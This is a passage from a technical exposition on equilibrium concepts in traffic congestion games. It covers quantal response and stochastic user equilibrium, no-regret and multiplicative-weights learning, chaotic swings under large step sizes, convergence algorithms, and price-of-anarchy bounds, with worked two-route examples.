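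Qiao and Sun's analysis of finite populations gives the entropy term a concrete meaning. Their travellers reconsider their routes one at a time, applying the logit formula to the delays that the others cause. In the long run, the probability of a particular assignment of travellers to routes is proportional to e^(−λΦ), where Φ is a discrete version of the potential. But many assignments can produce the same flow. With 100 travellers, there is one way to put everyone on A, 100 ways to put 99 there, and 4,950 ways to put 98 there. The entropy term measures this number. As each traveller becomes a smaller part of the traffic, the distribution concentrates on the stochastic user equilibrium.

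### Mistakes or tastes

The logit formula follows from assuming that each traveller adds a random term to the delay of each route and takes the route with the lowest total. If the terms are independent draws from the same Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with one longer tail, the choice probabilities are exactly logit. The standard deviation of the terms is about 1.28/λ, so with λ = 10 in the variant, it is 0.128, roughly an eighth of the delay on B.

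The random terms may represent mistakes. Travellers misjudge the delays or do not bother to work them out, and they may decide differently if they face the same choice tomorrow. The terms may also represent preferences that the analyst cannot see. Some people take B because it passes a school or a bakery, or because they dislike the junction on A. In that case nobody makes an error, and the analyst's table of delays omits some of what travellers care about. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, point out that QRE is then an ordinary Nash equilibrium of a larger game, in which each player knows their own tastes but only the distribution of other players' tastes.

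Total traffic counts cannot distinguish these two readings, since both give the same shares. With λ = 10, 16.3% of travellers take B although it is slower by 0.163. If they are mistaken, each of them loses 0.163 and better information would help. If they have good reasons for preferring B, a navigation app that shows A is quicker would not change their choice. Following individuals over time would help, because people with a stable preference for B would take it every day, while fresh mistakes would lead different people to take it each day.

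People may also differ in how noisy their choices are. *Quantal Response* finds that a representative player can have the average response of such a mixed population. In large enough games, however, no independent and identically distributed noise produces that response. A single λ for all drivers is therefore an approximation, even if each driver follows the logit formula exactly.

### A bound on the excess cost

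Logit players give up only a limited amount. Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, use a standard equivalence between logit choice and optimisation with an entropy term. In terms of delays, the logit probabilities are the ones that minimise

Σₚ xₚdₚ + (1/λ) Σₚ xₚ ln xₚ

when the delays are held fixed. Always taking the quickest route would make this expression equal to the lowest delay, d_min, because the entropy of a certain choice is zero. The logit probabilities must do at least as well:

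Σₚ xₚdₚ + (1/λ) Σₚ xₚ ln xₚ ≤ d_min.

Moving the second term to the other side gives

excess cost = Σₚ xₚdₚ − d_min ≤ −(1/λ) Σₚ xₚ ln xₚ ≤ ln(n)/λ,

where n is the number of routes. The last step holds because entropy is never higher than ln n, its value when all n routes are equally likely. If there are tolls, d includes them.

In the variant, a share 1 − x of travellers lose 1 − x each by taking B, so the excess cost is (1 − x)²:

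| λ | Share on A | Excess cost | Bound ln(2)/λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.250 | none |
| 1 | 0.599 | 0.161 | 0.693 |
| 10 | 0.837 | 0.027 | 0.069 |
| → ∞ | → 1 | → 0 | → 0 |

The bound is loose for two routes, where the excess delay is at most about 0.28/λ, because errors are rare unless the two delays are nearly equal, in which case they add little delay. With 100 routes, the worst case is about 2.63/λ, compared with a bound of 4.61/λ. The bound grows slowly with the number of routes, reaching only 13.8/λ for a million.

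At a nonatomic QRE, delays are the same every day, so if travellers keep choosing by the logit formula, their average regret is the difference between their average delay and the delay on the best option. This difference is at most ln(n)/λ. In an atomic game, the same calculation applies to each player's expected delays. No player can reduce their expected delay by more than ln(n)/λ by switching to a fixed option, so a logit QRE is an approximate Nash equilibrium and therefore an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium.

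But logit players with a fixed λ are not generally no-regret players, because their regret need not vanish. In the variant with λ = 10, for example, it stays at 0.027 forever. Suppose instead that a player uses multiplicative weights, starts with equal weights on all routes, and faces constant delays. After T days, the player chooses each route with a probability proportional to e^(−ηTd). This is the logit formula with λ = ηT, so the player's precision grows every day instead of staying fixed as in QRE.

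Low regret does not imply QRE either. The two drivers in the earlier example could have low regret while adding a pointless detour, costing 0.3, every day. At a logit QRE, a driver takes a given road with the detour only e^(−0.3λ) times as often as without it, or about one-twentieth as often for λ = 10. QRE therefore limits how often players choose a bad option but never rules it out.

### Learning rules that lead to QRE

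Travellers can reach a logit QRE without solving any equations. Under perturbed best response, they look at the latest delays and choose by the logit formula. If only a few of them reconsider at a time, the traffic moves gradually from its current shares xₚ towards the logit response Lₚ. The function that the stochastic user equilibrium minimises then changes at a rate proportional to

(1/λ) Σₚ (ln xₚ − ln Lₚ)(Lₚ − xₚ).

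Whenever Lₚ is larger than xₚ, log Lₚ is also larger than log xₚ, so every term is negative or zero. The function keeps falling until the shares equal the logit response, which is the condition that defines QRE.

The adjustment has to be gradual. If all travellers in the variant with λ = 10 respond every day to the previous day's delays, traffic generally settles into a two-day cycle, with about 52% on A one day and 99% the next. If everyone starts on A and only half of the travellers reconsider each day, the share on A falls to 75% the next day and rises to 83.7% the day after.

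*Dynamic Tolling for Inducing Socially Optimal Traffic Loads* (Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) studies a version of this process on parallel routes. Each period, some travellers leave the network, and new arrivals choose routes according to the logit formula, based on the latest delays and tolls. For any fixed tolls, the average loads stop changing only at the stochastic user equilibrium.

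In smoothed fictitious play, players use the logit formula to respond to the delays that the average of all past traffic would produce. Each new day changes the average less than the day before did, so the steps shrink automatically and the average follows the same gradual path. Players must keep λ fixed, because a player who raised it over time would approach a best response instead.

### What could prove QRE wrong

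Haile and colleagues showed that QRE without restrictions on the noise can explain any pattern of play in any finite game, provided players use every option at least occasionally. Some set of random terms, each averaging zero, makes that pattern a QRE. This remains true if the terms must be independent across options, or if they must have the same distribution for every option, but not if both restrictions apply together.

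The variant shows how easy this is. Suppose an observer finds only 10% of travellers on A, where the delay is 0.1, and 90% on B, where it is 1. The observer can assume that everyone perceives A's delay correctly but underestimates B's by 1 with probability 0.9 and overestimates it by 9 with probability 0.1. These errors average zero. Nine-tenths of travellers then think B takes no time and choose it, so the observed traffic is a QRE. A good fit in one game is therefore evidence for QRE only if the analyst has restricted the noise beforehand.

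Goeree and colleagues replied in 2005 with regular QRE, which places conditions directly on the choice probabilities:

- Every option has a positive probability.
- Probabilities change smoothly with payoffs.
- Raising an option's payoff, with the others unchanged, raises its probability.
- An option with a higher payoff has a higher probability than one with a lower payoff.

The last condition excludes the example with 10% on A, because A is quicker and so must attract more than half of the traffic. But any share on A between 0.5 and 1 is still possible, and the logit formula can produce each such share with some value of λ. How much QRE excludes depends heavily on the game. In the original example, where B's delay is 1/2, regular QRE allows only a share of 1/2. If fewer than half of the travellers were on A, it would be quicker and should attract more than half, and the reverse holds if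 more than half were on it.

Goeree and colleagues illustrate regular QRE with a matching-pennies game, in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. When they raise the first player's payoff for one matching outcome from 1 to 9, only a sixth of all possible combinations of choice probabilities fit any regular QRE. The theory also predicts that this player will choose the better-paid option more often, while Nash equilibrium predicts no change.

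A stricter test keeps the same λ across games. An analyst who sees 83.7% of travellers on A in the variant can infer that λ is 10. If roadworks then raise B's delay to 1.2, the logit formula predicts that 93.4% will take A, and a count could contradict this. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, call the objection irrelevant in practice, because applied work assumes independent, identically distributed noise and usually fits one model to several treatments. However, they concede that there is no general reason to expect a value of λ from one experiment to predict well in another with different subjects and payments. Haile and colleagues list studies in which a fixed noise distribution worked across treatments and others in which it failed, and some researchers suspect that noise grows with the stakes. The logit formula cannot capture such growth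 with a fixed λ, because it treats a five-minute difference the same way on a ten-minute trip as on a two-hour trip.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since Haile and colleagues describe their result as a warning about what counts as a test of QRE, not a criticism of QRE itself. The warning matters for traffic because independent noise is hard to defend when routes overlap. Suppose routes A and B have the same constant delay, so that each attracts half of the travellers. If the analyst lists B twice because drivers on it can use either of two parallel side streets, the logit formula gives each of the three listed routes a third of the travellers, and B's total rises to two-thirds. Letting similar routes share part of their noise fixes this but restores some of the freedom that made QRE hard to test, so the analyst has to justify the pattern of shared noise from the road map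 before looking at the traffic.

### M equilibrium

Goeree and Louis (2018), in *M Equilibrium*, object to a different assumption of QRE, that players' beliefs are correct. They find it odd that people who make mistakes could solve equations that even a perfectly rational player could not solve exactly. QRE also requires everyone to hold the same beliefs, and a small change in beliefs upsets the equilibrium.

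In their alternative, players choose options with higher expected payoffs more often, given their beliefs, and those beliefs only have to rank the options in the same order as the true payoffs do. Beliefs may otherwise be wrong and may differ between players. The theory has no λ to estimate, and it predicts a set of outcomes that includes the QRE for every λ. In the variant, it allows any share on A from 0.5 to 1, as long as travellers believe that A is quicker, even if they are wrong about how much.

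Such a set may be too large to be useful. Goeree and Louis show that it shrinks quickly as the number of players and options grows. With two players and three options each, a single M equilibrium covers at most 1/36 of all possible combinations of choice probabilities. But according to *S Equilibrium* (2023), the sets can be unrealistically large even in simple games.

As with Nash equilibrium, the objection to assuming correct beliefs is weaker for daily commuters and stronger in the first weeks after a road opens or a toll starts, when travellers have little experience. M equilibrium fits that situation better, but it predicts only that between half and all of the traffic will take A, which is of little use to a planner.

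## Does no-regret play settle at the Nash equilibrium?

In nonatomic games, low regret keeps traffic close to Nash equilibrium on average and, if delays do not jump as traffic changes, on most single days. However, traffic may keep shifting between routes. Whether these swings die out depends on the learning rule travellers use, especially the size of its steps. In atomic games, low regret alone guarantees much less, as the example of drivers taking a pointless detour showed, so convergence results for those games concern particular algorithms.

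### The average flow

Suppose that every delay is affine, c(y) = ay + b with a and b at least zero, and that travellers' average regret over T days is at most ε. Blum and colleagues prove that the flow averaged over those days has an excess cost (average delay minus the quickest route's delay) of at most ε. For travellers of total mass 1 with the same origin and destination, the proof has three steps:

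1. Since y·c(y) is convex, the total delay at the average flow is no higher than the average of the daily total delays.
2. Since regret is at most ε, that average is no higher than ε plus the average delay on the best single route in hindsight.
3. Since delays are affine, the average delay on each road equals its delay at the average load. The best route in hindsight is therefore the quickest route at the average flow, with the same delay.

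Together, these steps show that the total delay at the average flow exceeds the quickest route's delay there by at most ε. Few travellers could therefore gain much by switching routes. If ε is 0.01, for example, at most 10% of them could cut their delay by more than 0.1.

But the average flow can match the equilibrium even when the daily flows do not. If all drivers switch together between A and B each day, the average share on A is exactly 1/2, the equilibrium, but the share on any single day is either 0 or 1. Low regret rules out that cycle but still allows smaller swings.

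### How far traffic can swing

Suppose the share on A is 1/2 + δ on odd days and 1/2 − δ on even days. Taking the same route every day would give an average delay of 1/2, whichever route it was. Total delay is x² − x/2 + 1/2, which is 1/2 + δ/2 + δ² on odd days and 1/2 − δ/2 + δ² on even days. The average is 1/2 + δ², so travellers' average regret is only δ². The excess delay on each day is much higher, because a share 1/2 + δ of travellers could save δ by switching to B on odd days or to A on even days.

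| Share on A | δ | Average regret δ² | Excess cost each day, δ/2 + δ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% to 55% | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0275 |
| 40% to 60% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 30% to 70% | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| 0% to 100% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

A regret of 0.01 therefore permits swings of 0.1 forever. To halve the swings, travellers must cut their regret to a quarter.

For this example, regret can be calculated exactly for any sequence of days. The total delay on a day is 1/2 + (x − 1/2)² + (x − 1/2)/2, and the best fixed route costs whichever is lower, 1/2 or the average share x̄. Subtracting gives

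average regret = average of (x − 1/2)² + |x̄ − 1/2|/2.

Regret can therefore vanish only if both the swings and the error in the average vanish. The size of the regret also limits how often the share on A can be far from 1/2. With a regret of 0.0001, the share can be more than 0.1 away from 1/2 on at most 1% of days.

### Curved delays and single days

If delays are not affine, the third step of the proof fails, because a road's average delay may differ from its delay at the average load. Blum and colleagues get around this by showing that low regret also limits how much delays can vary. They compare actual traffic with an imaginary population that repeats the average flow every day and faces the delays that actually occurred. That population's average cost is at least that of the best fixed route, so real travellers' average cost is at most ε higher than the imaginary population's. The difference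 between the two costs is the sum, over all roads, of the day-to-day covariance between load and delay, so this sum is at most ε. Because delays never fall as load rises, no covariance is negative, and each one is therefore also at most ε.

If no delay function is steeper than s, a road's delay can move by at most s times the change in its load. The average squared deviation of its delay from the delay at its average load is then at most s times the covariance, and hence at most sε. With m roads, each with a delay of at most 1, and routes with a total delay of at most n, Blum and colleagues obtain two bounds:

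- The average flow has an excess cost of at most ε + 2√(εsn).
- On all but a fraction m(sε)^(1/4) of days, that day's own flow has an excess cost of at most ε + 2√(εsn) + 2m^(3/4)(sε)^(1/4).

They also show that every traveller's route is nearly as good as the best available one on all but a small fraction of days, which rules out an unlucky minority that always does badly.

The second bound is weak because it contains fourth roots. In the two-route example with a regret of 0.0001, it guarantees an excess cost below about 0.36 on 80% of days, while the exact formula gives at most 0.06 on 99% of days. The bounds also shrink slowly. When regret falls as 1/√T, halving the bound takes 4 times as many days for the average flow with affine delays, 16 times as many for the average flow with curved delays, and 256 times as many for single days. These are worst-case figures, and actual traffic may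 settle much sooner.

Krichene and colleagues reach a similar conclusion through the potential. Since Φ is convex, its excess over its minimum on any day is at most that day's total delay minus the total the equilibrium flow would have had at the same delays. Averaged over time, this difference is at most the regret. As regret vanishes, Φ is therefore close to its minimum on all but a vanishing fraction of days. (They weight days by a declining sequence, so later days count for less.) Days when Φ is far from its minimum can still recur forever, because low regret does not stop everyone from making the same rare mistake on the same day.

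### Roads that jam suddenly

Some dependence on the slope is unavoidable, as Blum and colleagues show with two parallel roads. The delay on the first road jumps from 0 to 1 once more than a third of travellers take it, and the delay on the second does the same once more than two thirds take it. If exactly a third of travellers take the first road, nobody is delayed. Any other split delays everyone on one road and nobody on the other.

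Suppose the first road carries 1/3 + h of the traffic on odd days and 1/3 − h on even days, for some tiny h. On odd days the first road jams, and 1/3 + h of travellers have a delay of 1. On even days the second road jams, and 2/3 + h have a delay of 1. The average delay is 1/2 + h. Each road jams every other day, so always taking the same one would have given an average delay of 1/2, and the average regret is only h. Yet every day the average delay is at least 1/3 higher than the delay on the better road, because one road always has no delay.

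Traffic can therefore swing forever with almost no regret, and in this example the loads barely change. Traffic counts would look nearly identical to those at equilibrium, even while a third or more of the travellers sit in a jam they could have avoided. Real delays do not jump like this, but they come close on a road where a small increase in traffic turns free flow into a standstill.

### When the steps are too large

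Now suppose that all travellers use multiplicative weights with the same fixed step size η and the same starting probabilities. In the two-route example, each day's update changes the logarithm of the odds of taking A by −η(x − 1/2). Near the equilibrium, a share of 1/2 + d corresponds to log odds of about 4d, so

4d′ ≈ 4d − ηd, or d′ ≈ (1 − η/4)d.

Below η = 4, traffic approaches the equilibrium from one side. Between 4 and 8, it overshoots every day, but by less each time. Above 8, each overshoot is larger than the last, and the equilibrium is unstable.

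With η = 10 and 80% of travellers on A at the start, the share on A falls to 17%, rises to 85%, falls to 15%, then alternates between about 14% and 86%. The average delay is 0.626 instead of 0.5, and regret stays at 0.126. Multiplicative weights with a fixed step is not guaranteed to make regret vanish, so this does not contradict the convergence theorems.

Average traffic is still exactly at equilibrium. Over many days, the log odds change by −η times the sum of the daily differences x − 1/2. The log odds stay bounded in a cycle, so the average difference must tend to zero. Piliouras and colleagues report that Chotibut and colleagues (2020) found that the average difference between the two routes' costs also vanishes when traffic is chaotic. An analyst who looked only at monthly averages could not distinguish this traffic from a Nash equilibrium.

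The original example never develops anything more complicated than a two-day cycle, because its equilibrium is an even split. If B's delay is 0.3, the equilibrium share on A is 0.3 and becomes unstable at about η = 9.5. With η = 20, there is a three-day cycle in which the share on A is about 87% on the first day, almost zero on the second and 3% on the third. The average share is again the equilibrium share, but the average delay is 0.46 instead of 0.3. Li and Yorke proved in 1975 that a system of this kind with a three-step cycle also has cycles of every other length, and uncountably many starting points from which it never settles into any cycle. Mathematicians call this Li–Yorke chaos, but typical traffic need not look random. This three-day cycle attracts traffic that starts near it, so commuters could see a regular pattern.

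Chaos can also arise with only two players. Michou, Kontalexi and Fotakis (2026) report in *Last-Iterate Equilibrium Learning in Symmetric Congestion Games under Semi-Bandit Feedback* that Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras showed this in 2017 for a congestion game with exponential weights. In nonatomic games, Piliouras and colleagues also find chaos under projected gradient descent, so it is not limited to multiplicative weights.

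### The 2^p theorem

Piliouras and colleagues calculate how costly these swings can be. They take two parallel routes that both have delay x^p, where x is the route's own share of the traffic and p ≥ 1. The equilibrium is an even split, which is also the optimum, so Nash play causes no inefficiency at all. Under multiplicative weights, this equilibrium is stable if

η < 2^(p+1)/p.

Above this value, traffic settles into a two-day cycle between shares σ and 1 − σ. As η grows, σ tends to zero, so almost everyone takes one route one day and the other route the next. The average delay then tends to 1, compared with the optimum of (1/2)^p at the equilibrium. This is 2^p times the optimum, or 16 times for p = 4.

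Steps need not be absurdly large for the average cost to approach the limiting ratio. For p = 4, the equilibrium becomes unstable at η = 8. At η = 16, about 99.97% of travellers already take the same route each day, which puts the average cost within 0.2% of the 16-fold limit. The equilibrium delay is 1/16, so at η = 16, finding a route slower by that amount multiplies the odds of taking it by e^(−1), or 0.37. At the stability limit of η = 8, the factor is 0.61. Travellers in the original two-route example have to react far more strongly before the equilibrium becomes unstable, with a delay twice as long as usual cutting the odds to less than 2% of what they were.

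The model exaggerates the effect because, with delay x^p, an empty road takes no time to travel. On a real road, part of the journey time does not depend on traffic. If that part is the same on both routes, it cancels out when they are compared. It then lengthens the journey without making the swings worse, which lowers the ratio to the optimum.

### Smaller steps

The usual reply is that travellers should take smaller steps. In the two-route example, the equilibrium is stable for any fixed η below 8, and steps that shrink towards zero eventually fall below any such limit. Krichene and colleagues prove that daily traffic, not just its average over time, converges to the set of Nash equilibria if travellers use multiplicative weights, start with a positive probability on every route, and take steps that tend to zero but add up to infinity. As the steps shrink, the daily updates follow the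 rule's continuous-time version more closely, and in continuous time Φ falls without overshooting.

Piliouras and colleagues accept that suitable steps exist but doubt that selfish travellers would find them. In their model, the best fixed step is η = 2^p/p, measured in units of the delay when everyone takes the same route. With N travellers, that delay grows as N^p. A traveller who reacts to delays in minutes would have to know both N and p to choose the right step, and neither is easy to observe. Piliouras and colleagues also cite work by Bielawski and colleagues (2025), in which groups of travellers with different, uncoordinated step sizes still produce chaos.

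They argue that with shrinking steps, convergence may take too long to matter. With m routes and delays of degree p, they estimate that reducing regret to a small fraction of the equilibrium cost requires steps of order 1/m^p. If steps shrink as 1/√t, they take on the order of m^(2p) days to become that small. For ten routes and p = 4, that is 100 million days.

This is a strong objection to using the convergence theorems as forecasts, though it does not refute the theorems. It is a weaker argument that real traffic must be unstable, because the calculations assume that every traveller might change route every day. In the two-route example, a traveller who takes A with probability p changes that probability by about −ηp(1 − p)(x − 1/2). The equilibrium is stable as long as the average of ηp(1 − p) over all travellers is below 2. If everyone has p = 1/2, η must be below 8. If half of them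 take A on 95% of days and the other half on 5%, the limit rises to about 42. A population with strong habits can therefore be stable even if each person reacts sharply to delays. Experiments are needed to find out whether people have such habits.

### Finitely many players

In an atomic game, the potential is generally not convex in the players' probabilities, so the argument used by Krichene and colleagues no longer works. In the example of two drivers on identical roads, it is a Nash equilibrium for both to choose by coin toss, with an average delay of 1.5. But if the first driver slightly favours road 1 and the second slightly favours road 2, each driver's favoured road is also the better choice, so both preferences grow. With small steps, the drivers end up on separate roads with a delay of 1 each. They would return to the coin toss only if their probabilities were exactly the same.

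Kleinberg, Piliouras and Tardos proved a general version of this in *Multiplicative updates outperform generic no-regret learning in congestion games* (2009). According to Michou and colleagues, the continuous-time version of multiplicative weights approaches a set of weakly stable equilibria. For all but exceptional delay functions, these equilibria are pure, so nobody randomises. The result rules out lasting detours and many other outcomes that low regret alone permits. But it relies on continuous time, which removes the overshooting, and on players knowing what delay they would have faced on every option.

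Other researchers have designed algorithms for players with less information. In 2022, Cui, Xiong, Fazel and Du gave one that finds an approximate Nash equilibrium from total journey times alone, but without a regret guarantee for individual players. They asked whether one algorithm could do both. Panageas and colleagues found one in 2023 for players who see the delay on each road they used. *Polynomial Convergence of Bandit No-Regret Dynamics in Congestion Games* (Dadi, Panageas and colleagues, 2024) extended it to players who see only their total delay.

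These last two algorithms rely on a property of the potential. If players randomise independently, the rate at which the expected potential changes with a player's probability of using a road equals that road's expected delay for the player. So when all players adjust their probabilities to reduce their own delays, they jointly move down the potential. Players must also keep exploring. With road-by-road feedback, they do this by keeping a minimum probability on every road. When players observe only total delays, Dadi and colleagues have them keep a minimum probability on a small set of routes whose delays are enough to work out the delay on any other route.

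| Algorithm | What players see | Rounds needed for a possible gain of ε | Total regret after T rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui, Xiong and colleagues | Total delay | Grows as 1/ε⁶ | No guarantee |
| Panageas and colleagues | Delay on each road used | Grows as 1/ε⁵ | Grows as T^(4/5) |
| Dadi and colleagues | Total delay | Grows as 1/ε⁵ | Grows as T^(4/5) |
| Michou and colleagues | Delay and load on each road used | Grows as 1/ε³ | Grows as T^(2/3) if everyone uses the rule |

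The "possible gain" ε is the largest expected saving any player could get by switching. If the number of rounds grows as 1/ε⁵, reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 takes up to 100,000 times as many rounds. The bounds also depend on the number of players n and the number of roads m. In the bound from Panageas and colleagues, this factor is n⁶m⁷, which is 10¹³ with ten players and ten roads. The bounds show that learning does not take exponentially many rounds, but they give little indication of how quickly anyone would learn in practice.

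Convergence can be faster if the game has a strict Nash equilibrium, in which any player who switched alone would be worse off. *Convergence to Equilibrium of No-regret Dynamics in Congestion Games* (Cevher, Dadi and colleagues) gives a version of exponential weights that can approach such an equilibrium almost exponentially fast, with total regret that grows only as √T.

### Convergence in the last round

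The guarantees for the first three algorithms in the table apply to the best round or the average over all rounds, so play in the latest round could still be far from equilibrium. Michou and colleagues prove that players' current strategies converge to equilibrium. After t rounds, the expected squared distance from equilibrium is at most of order t^(−2/3), and the expected possible gain is at most of order t^(−1/3), whatever strategies the players started with.

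Their theorem applies to symmetric games, in which all players have the same options, and requires delays that strictly increase with load. Each player must know the number of players and observe the loads on the roads they use. The algorithm is meant to reach the equilibrium in which all players choose among the roads with the same probabilities. Since ordinary learning tends to drive players away from this equilibrium, the algorithm adds a penalty for differing from the group's average probabilities, which each player estimates from the observed loads.

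The algorithm may therefore select a poor equilibrium. In the two-driver game, it leads to the coin toss, with an average delay of 1.5, while ordinary learning would put the drivers on separate roads, with a delay of 1.

The penalty also removes the usual guarantee that a learner's average regret tends to zero whatever the other players do. Michou and colleagues consider the same two roads with an opponent who always takes road 1. The learner should always take road 2, but the penalty pulls the learner towards the opponent's choice. If the penalty has strength ρ > 1, the learner's average regret tends to 1 − 1/ρ. With ρ = 2, the learner joins the opponent on about half of all days. Michou and colleagues suggest that players could monitor their regret and drop the penalty if the regret grows too large. Such a rule might suit devices that share a network under one designer, but commuters are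 unlikely to follow it.

### Travellers who see only their own trips

The algorithms for players with limited feedback force the players to explore. But a commuter who considers only today's journey has no reason to try a route that looks slow. In *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments*, Fudenberg and He (2026) ask when travellers would choose to explore for their own benefit.

In their model, each road's delay is random, with probabilities that depend on its load. Travellers observe only the delays on the roads they drive, not total traffic or other people's choices. They start with prior beliefs about every road, update them by Bayes' rule, and choose routes to minimise their expected discounted cost over the rest of their time in the network. Each period, some travellers leave and newcomers with the original beliefs replace them. A traveller's effective patience β is the discount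 factor multiplied by the probability of still being in the network next period.

Fudenberg and He look for stationary flows, in which traffic stays constant even though travellers keep learning and changing routes. At such a flow, the excess cost equals the travellers' average regret. They prove that this regret tends to zero as β approaches 1, so the flow approaches the set of Wardrop equilibria.

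Patience helps because the loss from a trial is small compared with its later benefits. Suppose a traveller tries every route k times and then sticks to the one with the best average. If the traveller looks about H = 1/(1 − β) periods ahead, the trials cause a loss proportional to k, and the remaining risk of choosing badly adds an expected loss of about H/√k. With k near H^(2/3), the total loss is of order H^(2/3), which is negligible per period when H is large. An optimal plan must do at least as well on average over the traveller's beliefs.

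The theorem needs more than that average, because travellers could still do badly under delays they considered unlikely. The delays also change with β, because they depend on how much everyone explores. Fudenberg and He therefore prove that regret vanishes at the same rate whatever the true delays are. This requires a condition on prior beliefs, which excludes, for example, priors that put positive probability on one exact scenario. They give a case of two options in which the first always pays 1/2 and the second, unknown to the agent, always pays 1. The agent starts out 90% sure that the first pays exactly 1/2 and the second exactly 0. A single payment other than 1/2 from the first option would refute this belief, so the agent waits for one before trying the second. The first option never pays anything else, so the agent never tries the better option, however patient they are.

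Their traffic example is a version of the two-route game. Route A has a delay of 1 with probability x, its share of the traffic, and no delay otherwise. Route B always takes 1/2. Newcomers are pessimistic about A, with a Beta(3, 1) prior that puts its expected delay at 3/4. Successive trips on A without delay lower this estimate to 3/5, then 1/2, then 3/7, so A looks better than B only after the third trip.

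If β is below 1/3, nobody ever tries A. In units where the delay from always taking B is 1/2, the first trip on A alone has an expected delay of (1 − β) × 3/4, which is more than 1/2. In the only stationary flow, all traffic takes B, with a delay of 1/2. A is empty and has no delay, but travellers never find this out because none of them tries it.

More patient travellers do try A. One plan is to take A three times, stay if none of the trips was delayed, and otherwise switch to B for good. This plan's expected cost is 3/4 − 71β³/280, which is below 1/2 once β exceeds about 0.995. Travellers following an optimal plan may start trying A at a lower β. As β approaches 1, the share on A approaches 1/2, the Wardrop equilibrium.

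For commuters who make the same trip hundreds of times, this is a more natural argument for equilibrium than any fixed learning rule. But it assumes that the flow is already stationary. Fudenberg and He prove that stationary flows exist and that they are close to equilibrium when travellers are patient, but they don't prove that traffic would reach a stationary flow if it didn't start in one.

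## How much delay does each assumption predict?

In the two-route example, where B's delay is 1/2, all three assumptions predict an average delay of 1/2 in the long run. The predictions differ in the variant where B's delay is 1. At the Nash equilibrium, everyone takes A and the delay is 1. No-regret travellers also have an average delay close to 1 in the long run, because their average regret is the average of (1 − x)², which approaches zero only if almost everyone takes A on almost every day. Logit travellers with λ = 10 have an average delay of 0.863, because some of them take B although it is slower.

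Nobody can list every outcome that an assumption allows on a large network, so researchers prove upper bounds on delay instead. One short argument gives a bound for all three assumptions.

### The smoothness argument

Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, identified a step that many price-of-anarchy proofs share. (A conference version appeared in 2009.) Let z be any joint choice of the players, and z* the joint choice with the lowest social cost. Imagine that each player in turn switches alone to their part of z*, while everyone else stays at z. The game is smooth, with parameters a and b, if the costs of these hypothetical switches satisfy

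Σᵢ cᵢ(z*ᵢ, z₋ᵢ) ≤ a·C(z*) + b·C(z)

for every z, with b below 1. Small values of a and b mean that players cannot do much damage to one another.

At a Nash equilibrium no switch lowers a player's cost, so C(z) is at most the left-hand side. Therefore C(z) ≤ a·C(z*) + b·C(z), and rearranging gives

C(z) ≤ a/(1 − b) · C(z*).

This proof uses very little of the Nash assumption. It needs only that no player would gain by switching to one particular option, their part of the optimum. That option is the same every day, so it is among the fixed options that define regret. If player i has regret rᵢ over T days, their average cost is at most rᵢ plus the average cost of always playing z*ᵢ. The smoothness inequality holds for every z, so it applies on each day, whatever the players did. Adding up over players and averaging over days gives

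average C ≤ a·C(z*) + b·(average C) + Σᵢ rᵢ,

average C ≤ [a·C(z*) + Σᵢ rᵢ]/(1 − b).

As the regrets approach zero, this bound approaches the Nash bound, a/(1 − b). It holds even if play keeps changing from day to day. Only the sum of the regrets matters, so one player's negative regret can offset another's positive regret.

### Five halves for a few drivers

Suppose that each road in an atomic game has an affine delay sk + f, where k is the number of drivers on it. Let u be the number who would use the road in the optimum. If those u drivers switch to it one at a time, each meets at most k + 1 users, so their costs on this road add up to at most u[s(k + 1) + f]. For whole numbers,

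u(k + 1) ≤ (5/3)u² + (1/3)k²,

so the total is at most 5/3 of the road's cost in the optimum plus 1/3 of its current cost. Summing over roads gives a = 5/3 and b = 1/3, and the bound is (5/3)/(2/3) = 5/2. Two teams, Awerbuch and colleagues and Christodoulou and Koutsoupias, first proved it for pure Nash equilibria in 2005.

A Nash equilibrium can have 5/2 times the lowest possible delay with only three drivers and six roads. The drivers are arranged in a circle, and each is assigned two roads, g and h. The delay on a road is the number of drivers on it. Each driver can take a short route, their own g and h, or a long route, the next driver's g and both other drivers' h roads. If all three take the short route, nobody shares a road and each has a delay of 2, the lowest possible. If all three take the long route, every g road has one user and every h road has two, so each driver has a delay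 of 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. A driver who switched alone to the short route would share g with one other driver and h with two, for a delay of 2 + 3 = 5. Nobody gains by switching, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

Roughgarden also proved that for congestion games with delay functions from any given class, smoothness arguments give the best possible worst-case bound, even for pure Nash equilibria. Weakening the assumption from Nash to no regret therefore doesn't change the worst-case bound for the class as a whole. It can still allow more delay in a particular game. For the two drivers on identical roads, every pure equilibrium has an average delay of 1, while no-regret play can average anything up to 1.5.

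### Four thirds for many small travellers

In nonatomic games with affine delays the bound falls to 4/3, a result of Roughgarden and Tardos (2002). Fudenberg and He give a version for flows that are only close to equilibrium, based on a proof by Blum and colleagues:

C ≤ 4/3 · (C* + excess cost),

where C* is the lowest possible social cost and travellers have total mass 1.

The proof compares the actual flow, with load y on each road, to the optimal flow, with load y*. Hold the delays at their actual values c(y). If everyone took a cheapest route, the total would be C minus the excess cost. The optimal flow cannot do better than that at the same delays, so

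C − excess cost ≤ Σ y*·c(y).

With c(y) = sy + f, each term on the right equals y*·c(y*) + s·y*(y − y*). The numbers y* and y − y* add up to y, so their product is at most y²/4. Each term is therefore at most the road's total delay at the optimum plus a quarter of its actual total delay, and the sum is at most C* + C/4. Subtracting C/4 from both sides gives the result. In the notation above, a = 1 and b = 1/4.

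The same steps work if traffic changes from day to day, except that the average regret replaces the excess cost and C becomes the average over days. In the daily cycle where everyone alternates between A and B, the average delay is 0.75 and the regret is 0.25, so the bound is 4/3 × (7/16 + 1/4) = 0.917. Travellers who use multiplicative weights with η = 10 end up with an average delay of 0.626 and a regret of 0.126, so the bound is 0.751. The 2^p losses under large steps are consistent with such bounds, since those travellers have high regret and the bound rises with regret.

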